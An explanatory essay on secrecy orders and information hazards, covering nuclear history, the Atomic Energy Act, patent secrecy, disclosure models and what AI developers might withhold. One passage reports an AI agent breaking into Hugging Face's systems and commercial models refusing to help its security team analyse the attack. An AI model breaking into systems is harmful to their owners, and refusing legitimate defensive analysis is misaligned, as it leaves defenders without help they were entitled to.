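# Secrecy orders and confidential government directives against hazardous technical knowledge

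## What a secret order can hide

Governments sometimes try to contain dangerous technical knowledge by ordering or asking the people who have it to stay silent. This knowledge poses an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as a working method for enriching uranium. The United States has the most developed law on the subject. Its officials can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application, forbid a telephone company to mention that the FBI has demanded customer records, or tell a single exporter by private letter that it now needs a licence. They have also asked biologists to cut details from papers and cryptographers to submit manuscripts before publication. Since August 2026 the White House has had an unpublished framework for reviewing the most capable AI models.

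When an order is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it was sensible, the people under it may struggle to contest it, and other researchers never learn what went wrong. This leaves open when secrecy reduces harm enough to justify these drawbacks, and who can check that judgement. Secrecy News (2021), discussing a history of nuclear secrecy by Alex Wellerstein, notes that people were already asking what secrecy could accomplish, and what its hazards were, by the time of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

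Much of the law concerns dual-use technology, which has both ordinary and dangerous uses. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, for example, and bombers have packed it into trucks. Classification is a government's formal restriction of information to people it has cleared, and a breach can mean prison. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* gives the usual American test for classification as whether unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage to the national security". If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled chip drawings to a colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, even though nothing has left the building.

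### Four objects of secrecy

Officials can hide the technical knowledge itself, the existence of an order, the reasons for the order, or the general criteria the government uses to decide when to issue one. In practice, they can hide some of these without hiding the others, and the argument for hiding each is different.

The simplest thing a secret order can hide is the technical knowledge itself. Keeping a design secret prevents others from building from it, at least until someone else works it out independently. Patent secrecy orders serve this purpose. While an order is in force, the applicant may not disclose the invention and the Patent Office may not grant the patent.

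The existence of an order can also be kept secret. A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records, issued without a judge's approval. It usually comes with a gag order that forbids the company to reveal that it received the demand. The FBI's concern is that a suspect might hear of the inquiry. When an order covers hazardous knowledge, there is a further reason to hide it, because revealing the order can draw attention to that knowledge. Even an unexplained silence can do this. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, that uranium occasionally splits spontaneously. By one later account, the lack of any American response helped to convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project.

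Officials can also let an order be known but hide the reasons for it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the AI company received an export order against two of its models in June 2026 that contained no specific details of the security concern. The recipient of such an order can comply but can hardly fix or dispute the fault, and a competitor with the same fault learns nothing useful.

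Hidden criteria affect even people who have received no order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes how the president told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", subject to the government's review framework. The White House finalised that framework in August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. Secrecy has some merit, since a developer who knew the threshold could aim to land just below it, but it also prevents developers from planning for the threshold.

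### From order to request

Secrecy measures also range from orders that a named party must obey under threat of prosecution to requests that the holder of the knowledge is free to refuse. The Commerce Department's is-informed letters are binding orders. In each one, the department privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence for something the published rules did not restrict. The June letter came with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

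| Instrument | What it mainly hides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Knowledge | Binding on everyone, with no order needed |
| Patent secrecy order | Knowledge | Binding order |
| National security letter with gag order | Existence and contents of the demand | Binding order |
| Is-informed letter | Existence of the order and often its reasons, unless the recipient discloses them | Binding order |
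| Redaction in biology | Knowledge, usually the hazardous details | Negotiated request |
| Prepublication review in cryptography | Knowledge | Request |
| Framework for frontier AI models | Criteria | Request, at least on paper |

A request can be hard to distinguish from an order when the agency making it also has the power to compel. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body then in charge of American nuclear work, asked *Scientific American* to delete parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American classification system, records this as a request. He records another from the later 1960s, when the Commission asked four companies to stop private research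 on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did. In both cases, a statute gave the Commission control of such information.

The AI framework raises the same difficulty. The executive order behind it disclaims mandatory licensing, but the full title of Conner's paper calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A request can leave its recipient with less recourse than a binding order, which is a legal act the recipient can contest. In the view of the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor, a developer who volunteers a model for review has limited ability to challenge the resulting designation, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard.

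### Szilard and the graphite measurement

Physicists began nuclear secrecy before any government asked for it. Enrico Fermi, who opposed it at the time, later said that neither generals nor security officers had started it (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). He held Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who was in New York by 1939, mostly responsible. In *Scientists with a secret* (*Physics Today*, 1976), Weart pieced the episode together from private papers and interviews.

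Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Early in 1939, after chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, he pressed colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

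The 1939 pact failed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris would not join, partly because its members seriously doubted that every other laboratory would keep to the agreement. In April the group published an estimate that each splitting nucleus released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Germany and Britain wrote to their governments soon afterwards.

In February 1940 Szilard, acting alone, withheld one of his own papers, on chain reactions in uranium and carbon. The receipt from Tate (1940), editor of the *Physical Review*, is dated 14 February. When Szilard took the matter to the government's uranium committee that April, the government would not act, but an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary.

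That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found very little absorption. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side. By June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Breit meant to publish everything eventually with its original date, so authors would keep their claim to priority.

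Even then, the scheme did not stop the *Physical Review* from publishing a letter on 15 June from two Berkeley physicists on the production of neptunium, the first step on the route to plutonium. Voluntary silence works only if everyone recognises which of their results need to be kept secret, and these two had not seen what their work had to do with fission.

The graphite figure became the standard example of secrecy that worked. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured neutron absorption in German graphite and got a much higher figure than the American one. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Quist suggests that German efforts might have gone significantly differently if the Germans had known the American result, and Weart allows that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the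 war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the premise that a German blunder decided the matter. They used modern data to recalculate the measurements in the wartime reports. The corrected neutron absorption cross section of the German graphite is about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 to 5.5 for four American graphites of 1942. A lower figure is better for a reactor. The German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and heating could not remove it. American success depended on an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, that a manufacturer had found in Pennsylvania. Germany had no comparable supply and was short of coke even for steel. Its army reviewers knew about the boron by February 1942 and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

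Fermi and Anderson reported 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon, close to the modern value of about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think the result was this close because of errors in the experiment. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already predicted 3 millibarns in 1939.

Publication in 1940 would have repeated what the Germans' own theorist had already told them, that pure carbon ought to work. It might have led Bothe to suspect impurities in his graphite rather than the carbon itself, but it would not have supplied the coke. The silence probably achieved less than is usually claimed. It also hindered the Allies, because British reactor researchers, following French colleagues who had escaped to England, continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. This does not make Szilard's decision unreasonable, because he could not have known the state of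 German coke supplies. Historians can assess it now only because an American mission collected 394 of the German programme's papers after the war.

### Information that is born secret

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent law through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist reports that legislators found the two too difficult to separate, and the final Act covered almost everything.

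Information is ordinarily classified only after an official reviews it and judges that its release would do damage. Anything that fits the statutory definition of Restricted Data, however, is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". A physicist with no government contract or security clearance can create Restricted Data at home, and is then forbidden to pass it to anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist points out that the physicist might not even have the right to keep it.

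The secrecy has no fixed end. Until 1954, information could be released only if publishing it would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Congress then relaxed the test to require only that publication pose no "undue risk", but information remained secret by default. Even a president probably cannot lift the secrecy just by declaring the information unclassified (Wellerstein 2022, *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*).

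The Atomic Energy Act keeps knowledge secret under public criteria, since anyone can read the definition of Restricted Data in the statute. In that respect it is less secretive than the AI framework of 2026. But researchers could not always tell from the definition what they were allowed to publish. In the late 1940s, many feared that publishing any finding might break the law, so commentators urged the Atomic Energy Commission to publish catalogues of what fell outside the category.

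Officials have seldom used the Act against private citizens. Under 1998 regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy may determine that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such determination, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The government has sued only one private party for refusing to comply, the magazine *The Progressive*, which in 1979 planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Goodale (1979) observed in *‘Born Classified’*, a *New York Law Journal* column, that under the government's theory it did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government. A district court temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the suit after another publication printed essentially the same information. No higher court decided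 whether Congress may make an idea secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

Mark and Scher nevertheless regard the Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. But they warn that a court would treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before it takes place, and would presume it unconstitutional.

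## When withholding knowledge prevents harm

Szilard's silence about graphite could have mattered a great deal if the Germans had lacked only the American measurement of its neutron absorption, but they also lacked pure coke. The case for withholding knowledge therefore depends on what its likely misusers are missing and how soon they would find it themselves.

### Four kinds of hazard

Bostrom (2011) gave the subject much of its vocabulary in *Information Hazards*. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. Once capable physicists realize that splitting uranium could power a bomb, they can work out much of the rest, and proof that someone has already built one encourages them to try.

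An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and experts who publicly worry about one of them make the choice easier. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern over bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. Bostrom's examples include bad role models and ways of organising a firm that a rival can imitate.

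Secrecy works better for some of these hazards than for others. An official can lock up a blueprint, but anyone who hears an idea can pass it on in a sentence. Anyone who watches the organisation at work can see its template. With an attention hazard, a clumsy order can itself cause harm by drawing attention to the information.

Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, since ignorance is also dangerous, and often more so. He did not conclude that governments should suppress more information. He warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes chiefly from their access to classified information.

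### Who could use the knowledge

The danger of sharing a fact can depend on who receives it. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered facts can circulate widely when the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, because those people probably know them already and the defenders may not. When the misusers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery is risky, because many of them would never have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) write in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but not make it themselves.

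Most dangerous projects also need several pieces of knowledge, and the one that is hardest to find accounts for most of the hazard. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. If so, withholding a paper protects less than it seems to.

Lewis and colleagues apply this reasoning to two discoveries. One was the 2001 report by Australian researchers that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the possibility of a smallpox virus that could defeat its vaccine. The worst case was a threat to civilisation, so Lewis and colleagues think publication needed a stronger justification.

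In 2013 another group found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. The worst case was a new terrorist weapon, well short of a global catastrophe, and the secrecy kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. Some of them eventually received the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The danger was much smaller than the discoverers had believed, and withholding the sequence had probably delayed that finding.

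### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people hold the same dangerous finding, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in the model wants the common good, and each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error. Even if the true value is negative, someone whose error is optimistic enough will publish. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate in the group, which tends to exceed the true value by more in larger groups.

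Suppose that each of n people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging publication safe, and publishes if so. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If ten people each judge correctly nine times in ten (p = 0.1), this chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 22 people, it is about 90%.

Bostrom and colleagues offer *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article as a possible example. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it. The magazine's staff worked it out and judged that the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the harm of helping other countries build the bomb.

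By this arithmetic, a central rule, under which one body decides for everyone, makes mistaken publication less likely, even if the rule is arbitrary. Letting only the tallest of the ten decide, a deliberately silly example from Bostrom and colleagues, cuts the chance of a mistaken publication from 65% to 10%. Under a majority vote, at least six of the ten must err at once, which happens about once in 7,000 cases. For AI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results to verification authorities before publication. It cites as precedents the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act, which authorises patent secrecy orders.

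A central rule has to end in a single decision, however. If ten reviewers each have a veto, and each wrongly objects to a harmless paper one time in ten, they will block 65% of harmless papers. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one member can block an action that the others support, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A national rule also doesn't solve the problem between countries, because the country that views publication most favourably will allow it.

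Real judgements are rarely independent. Researchers in a field read the same papers and share assumptions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the ten people form two camps of five, and the members of each camp always agree, the chance of publication is only 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If all ten always agree, it is 10%. This weakens the curse, but it also makes a vote less protective, because a mistake that most people share will win the vote.

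People also act on what they expect others to do, as Joliot's group did when it stayed out of Szilard's pact. Someone who expects a rival to publish sees little harm in publishing first, so one likely defector can raise p for the whole field. Shevlane and Dafoe would reject this excuse, because they argue that researchers should ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

The hardest case for the argument is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects. This is a good answer for a public proposal to cool the climate, but outsiders can hardly vote on a document they are not allowed to see.

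Recent proposals aim to let outsiders check the decision without seeing the secret. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the research organisation RAND propose scoring a finding by the probability and impact of misuse, and adding an independent reviewer to the lead researcher and management. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee, including an outside expert, rule on each restriction. Its members would sign a public log to prevent the hazard exception from becoming a cover for selective secrecy, but the hazardous content would stay private.

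### Months of exposure

Whoever decides, whether withholding knowledge prevents harm depends largely on timing. Attackers can exploit some flaws until defenders fix them. If the discoverer of such a flaw publishes it, both sides learn of it at the same time, and users are exposed until the defenders finish a fix at month D_p. If the discoverer tells only a small group, users are safe until someone else rediscovers the flaw at month R. They are then exposed until the small group finishes its fix at month D_s, usually later than D_p because fewer people are working on it. For example, D_p might be 6 and D_s might be 12.

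| Month of rediscovery (R) | Months exposed after publication | Months exposed under secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 or later | 6 | 0 |

Exposure under secrecy lasts D_s − R months, or zero if the small group finishes first. Secrecy is better when this is less than D_p, which means rediscovery must take longer than D_s − D_p, here six months. That difference is the extra time defenders need because so few of them know.

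Officials can strengthen the case for secrecy by briefing more of the people who can help build a defence, which shortens D_s, the time a defence takes under secrecy. If only one software company can repair its product, a small group may be as fast as the whole world, and any rediscovery lag (R) then favours waiting. If no defence exists, exposure is permanent once it begins, and secrecy delays it by R months. Nuclear weapons come close to this case because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

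Officials do not know R in advance, and this uncertainty weakens the case for secrecy. If the chance of rediscovery is the same at every moment and the average lag is m months, average exposure under secrecy is D_s − m(1 − e^(−D_s/m)). An average lag of six months gives 6.8 months of exposure, which is worse than publication, although a lag of exactly six months would make the two equal. Secrecy breaks even only when the average lag reaches about 7.5 months, because each month of earlier rediscovery adds a month of exposure, while a delay past month 12 brings no further benefit.

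The model counts months of exposure but not how much harm each month does. Publication informs every reader, whereas a rediscovery may inform only one laboratory that keeps it secret. If a month of exposure after rediscovery does a quarter as much harm as one after publication, the eight months in the top row count as two, and secrecy is the better choice there too. But a hostile state that secretly finds the flaw may do more damage because nobody is looking for it. The model also leaves out leaks from the small group, fixes that fail, and publication's contribution to ordinary research.

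*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a fuller model for the release of AI models, including the case where selected defenders receive a model early. If defenders deploy protection at a constant rate μ and adversaries obtain a substitute at a constant rate λ, the probability that the defenders finish before the adversaries do and before general release at time τ is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). If the defenders need two years on average and the adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11.0% of the time, and an unlimited one about 11.1%.

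Measurements that could settle the matter are scarce. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, of how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. In cyber tests, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the rediscovery lag were the same, the example's six-month break-even point would fall within the four-to-seven-month range. This is only a rough guide, because an adversary might steal a model sooner or take longer to put an equivalent one to use.

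Less is known about how fast a small group works. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes that whoever finds a dangerous capability report it to a coordinator, who would pass the report to defenders. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse of this kind for software flaws found with AI. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws are repaired.

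### What an AI developer might withhold

A developer or government that finds a dangerous capability in an AI model can withhold any of five things: that a concern exists, its domain, the threshold at which the model counts as dangerous, the method that brings out the capability, and the model's weights. Knowing that a concern exists helps an attacker least, and having the weights helps most, because they are the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power can run.

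Announcing that a concern exists about a model may prompt attackers to probe it before its developer has a fix, which is the best reason to delay the announcement. But attackers probe every new model anyway, and knowing only that a concern exists gives them little to work with. If the concern is never disclosed, outsiders cannot ask whether the developer fixed the fault. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of choices for outside evaluators, from concealing that an assessment took place to publishing detailed reports. A short statement of findings falls between these and takes less work to screen for sensitive details than a full report.

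Silence at this level can also protect the company more than the public. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that companies without liability protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they learn about risks. But guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, leans towards disclosure. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* generally makes high-level findings public, and suggests that researchers might still publish a model's overall risk level even when the model has crossed a danger threshold.

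An attacker learns almost nothing from a general domain such as "biology" or "cyber", since developers openly test for both, but a subfield narrows the attacker's search. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the general domain and lets evaluators withhold the subfield if the results are worrying. But hospitals and network operators can't prepare for a threat they haven't been told about, so they should at least learn the subfield privately.

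Caution about biological and chemical details already leaves great uncertainty about the size of the risk that AI will help people make weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study this risk may break national security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless substitute tasks instead. Much of the relevant data is also classified.

Publishing a danger threshold tempts developers to aim just below it and could help attackers look for models that narrowly escaped review. But the threshold contains no instructions for doing harm, so keeping it secret adds little safety, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the government applies the threshold evenly. Examiners solve a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. Governments could likewise state the level of ability that concerns them and keep the test items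 private, which would make it harder to train a model to pass.

Publishing a threshold does not ensure that the public learns when a model crosses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's promise to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer kept discretion over what it would share and did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

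Experts disagree most about whether to withhold the eliciting method. Evaluators bring out hidden capabilities with special prompts, extra training or added software tools, and a working method could let an unskilled person do the same. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest but warns that sharing methods for eliciting more of them could be sensitive.

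The case against secrecy is that an evaluator with weak methods will underestimate how dangerous a model is, and that readers need to know the method to interpret a result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed developers' published tests and found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results from benchmarks, which are question sets that a computer marks. Computer security researchers made the same argument earlier. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), they have overwhelmingly supported work on dual-use tools, partly because only studying the tools shows how to limit the harm.

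Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to publish elicitation methods, but the group did not reach a consensus. The compromise was to share the methods among trusted agencies, researchers and developers, and perhaps to publish the general approach or the hours of effort. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting transcripts so that evaluators can verify a result without receiving hazardous details they do not need.

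If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repair the fault alone, so D_s is short, and a brief silence is easy to justify. The Frontier Model Forum suggests wider sharing once the developer has fixed the fault, or after a set time such as 12 months. If the method works on weights people have already downloaded, nobody can repair every copy. Silence helps only until someone rediscovers the method, unless defenders can use the time to strengthen something else, such as the software the model might attack.

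The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because releasing them makes the model's full capability available and cannot be undone. Skilled users can remove the safeguards. People who could neither build nor steal a comparable model gain the most from a release.

The best argument for releasing a model's weights is that withholding them does not weaken adversaries who already have a model, but can weaken defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Commey cautions that the episode does not show that releasing weights would have prevented the break-in. A vetted defender could also receive a private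 copy without a public release.

Developers also have revenue at stake. Commey observes that closed access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, while a company that gives away its model weights may gain users and leave others to suffer the harm from misuse.

The dispute over releasing model weights began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing mass-produced fake news, the company released it in stages, with the largest version coming out 264 days after the announcement. Before then, two master's students at Brown University had published their own replication to show that holding back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that such critics had borrowed a rule from software security, where repairs are quick and easy. Criminals had by then used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone,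 and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. This argument is weaker for models that find software flaws, since those flaws can be patched.

### Whether secrecy gives the secret away

Visible secrecy can alert an adversary to the research it is meant to hide. Georgy Flerov, one of two Soviet physicists who reported spontaneous fission in 1940, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend building a Soviet bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

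Deleting information after publication can be just as revealing. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project. One sentence described a problem that had nearly stopped the project's plutonium reactors. The edition published the next month omitted that sentence. The Russian translation followed the later edition but included the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who compared the texts in 1948, took this as evidence that a Soviet specialist had screened the report in great detail. Bostrom's less technical example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

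These cases show that secrecy can create an attention hazard or reveal an idea, but not that it reveals data. Flerov learned that a project probably existed, but nothing about how to build a reactor. The Soviets also had evidence besides his inference, since their intelligence services confirmed the Western work by 1943. Publication also attracts attention, and it discloses the contents.

In the exposure model, a signal matters to the extent that it brings rediscovery forward. If rediscovery would have come at month 9 and the break-even point is month 6, the signal has to save the adversary more than three months for secrecy to become the worse choice. A saving that large is plausible when the main obstacle is not knowing that something can be done, but much less plausible when the obstacle is a long series of experiments.

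The strength of the signal also depends on how officials impose the secrecy. By Weart's account, the physicists' self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete, so foreign readers had seen many papers before publication largely stopped. A standing review of every paper in a field reveals less than an order against one paper. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding what to restrict before the work begins, because a public dispute over a finished paper, such as the influenza dispute that began in 2011, draws attention to the methods that experts fear most. A statement that an AI model poses a cyber risk adds little to what attackers already assume, but an order that names a specific technique could tell them a lot.

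Officials who take the objection seriously have a reason to hide the order as well as the knowledge. Hiding the order works only while nobody notices that the knowledge is missing, and it rules out a public log from which outsiders could learn that anyone had made a decision.

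## Patent secrecy orders

Secrecy is hardest to notice when nobody expected to see the hidden knowledge, which is usually the case with a patent application. The US Patent and Trademark Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so few outsiders would notice if a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 kept one from being published.

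A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. The description must be good enough for a skilled person to build from, so it is also useful to foreign governments. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database. A Navy lawyer made a similar point to Congress in 1950, using the example of a paint that kept barnacles off warships. The lawyer could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time, but wanted any patent application for it kept secret because such a document "is a book which tells the complete story".

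The Navy later developed another such paint, patented it without any secrecy orders, and licensed it to 24 companies. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) used the two paints to show how much the idea of a threat to national security can change. Its report is still the fullest public account of how the Act works in practice.

### From application to order

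The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out different procedures depending on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because its own engineers made it. If it does, the head of the interested agency needs only to believe that publication "might" harm national security, and the Commissioner of Patents must then order secrecy. If it has no such interest, the Patent Office first identifies applications whose publication might be harmful and shows them to the defence agencies. The Commissioner must order secrecy if an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security".

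The Patent Office cannot overrule an agency that requests a secrecy order. The House committee found that the Office could do little more than point out that someone had already published the invention. The committee also considered the standard for imposing an order, that disclosure "would be detrimental" in the opinion of an agency head, looser than the usual test for classifying documents. In practice, the Defense Department had delegated the decision to much lower-ranking officials.

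Examiners with security clearances first screen applications against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. In fiscal 1979 they referred 4,829 of 107,409 applications to the agencies, which requested orders on 243. Of those, 200 were already marked as classified when they reached the Office. The other 43, fewer than one for every hundred referrals, had no such markings.

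The current lists are themselves classified. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes a 1971 version that the government released on request. It included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The released copy of the 2009 list shows little beyond broad headings such as "Vehicles". Britain, which has a reciprocal patent secrecy arrangement with the United States, released a similar list in 2008 with few deletions. Officials usually defend such redactions by arguing that an adversary could piece together a weakness from many harmless fragments. Nestor reasonably doubts that the American list needs so many more redactions than the British one, since an inventor who has never seen the list cannot know that a new kind of raft might interest the Navy.

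The order bans disclosure to anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the applicant's own employees. The form in use in 1978, which Bremer (1978) attached to *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, also required applicants to warn anyone they had already told. They were not to warn foreigners or people abroad, but had to report them to the Patent Office. The form did not expressly forbid applicants to reveal that the order existed, whereas a gag order on a national security letter does, and this difference mattered a great deal in 1978.

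Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits every claim against the government based on it. Giving up the application does not end the order, which the Office regards as binding until an agency lifts it or lets it lapse.

An order lasts one year, but the agency that requested it can renew it a year at a time, without limit, by determining that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a declared national emergency, orders continue without renewal until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and its legal effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979, so nobody had to review an order during that time. When the agencies then had to justify each order, they renewed 3,300. The number in force had never fallen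 below about 4,100 over the previous two decades, so at least several hundred orders seem to have stayed in force mainly because no agency had to justify them.

An applicant who objects must first petition the Patent Office, which forwards the petition to the agency that requested the order. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after a refusal. The House committee learned of three appeals since 1958, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary ruled. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, estimates that the Office will receive about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or allow some disclosure. These are very few for more than 6,000 orders, although most bind government employees and contractors, who have little reason to object.

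### Three types of order

The same notice describes three types of order, which differ in how much the applicant may still do:

- A Secrecy Order and Permit for Foreign Filing in Certain Countries is the mildest. It allows the widest use of the technical data and blocks publication or disclosure that would amount to an illegal export. The applicant can still seek a patent in some allied countries, such as Britain.
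- A Secrecy Order and Permit for Disclosing Classified Information covers applications that contain classified data. The applicant may share the data only under the rules for any other classified material.
- A General Secrecy Order covers cases that the other two do not fit, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department.

The mildest type of secrecy order is also the most common. It accounted for 355 of the 674 new orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Much of the technology counted as secret is therefore unclassified, but the government wants to keep it from certain foreign buyers.

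### Orders in force

The number of orders in force has grown slowly for two decades.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | 29 |
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
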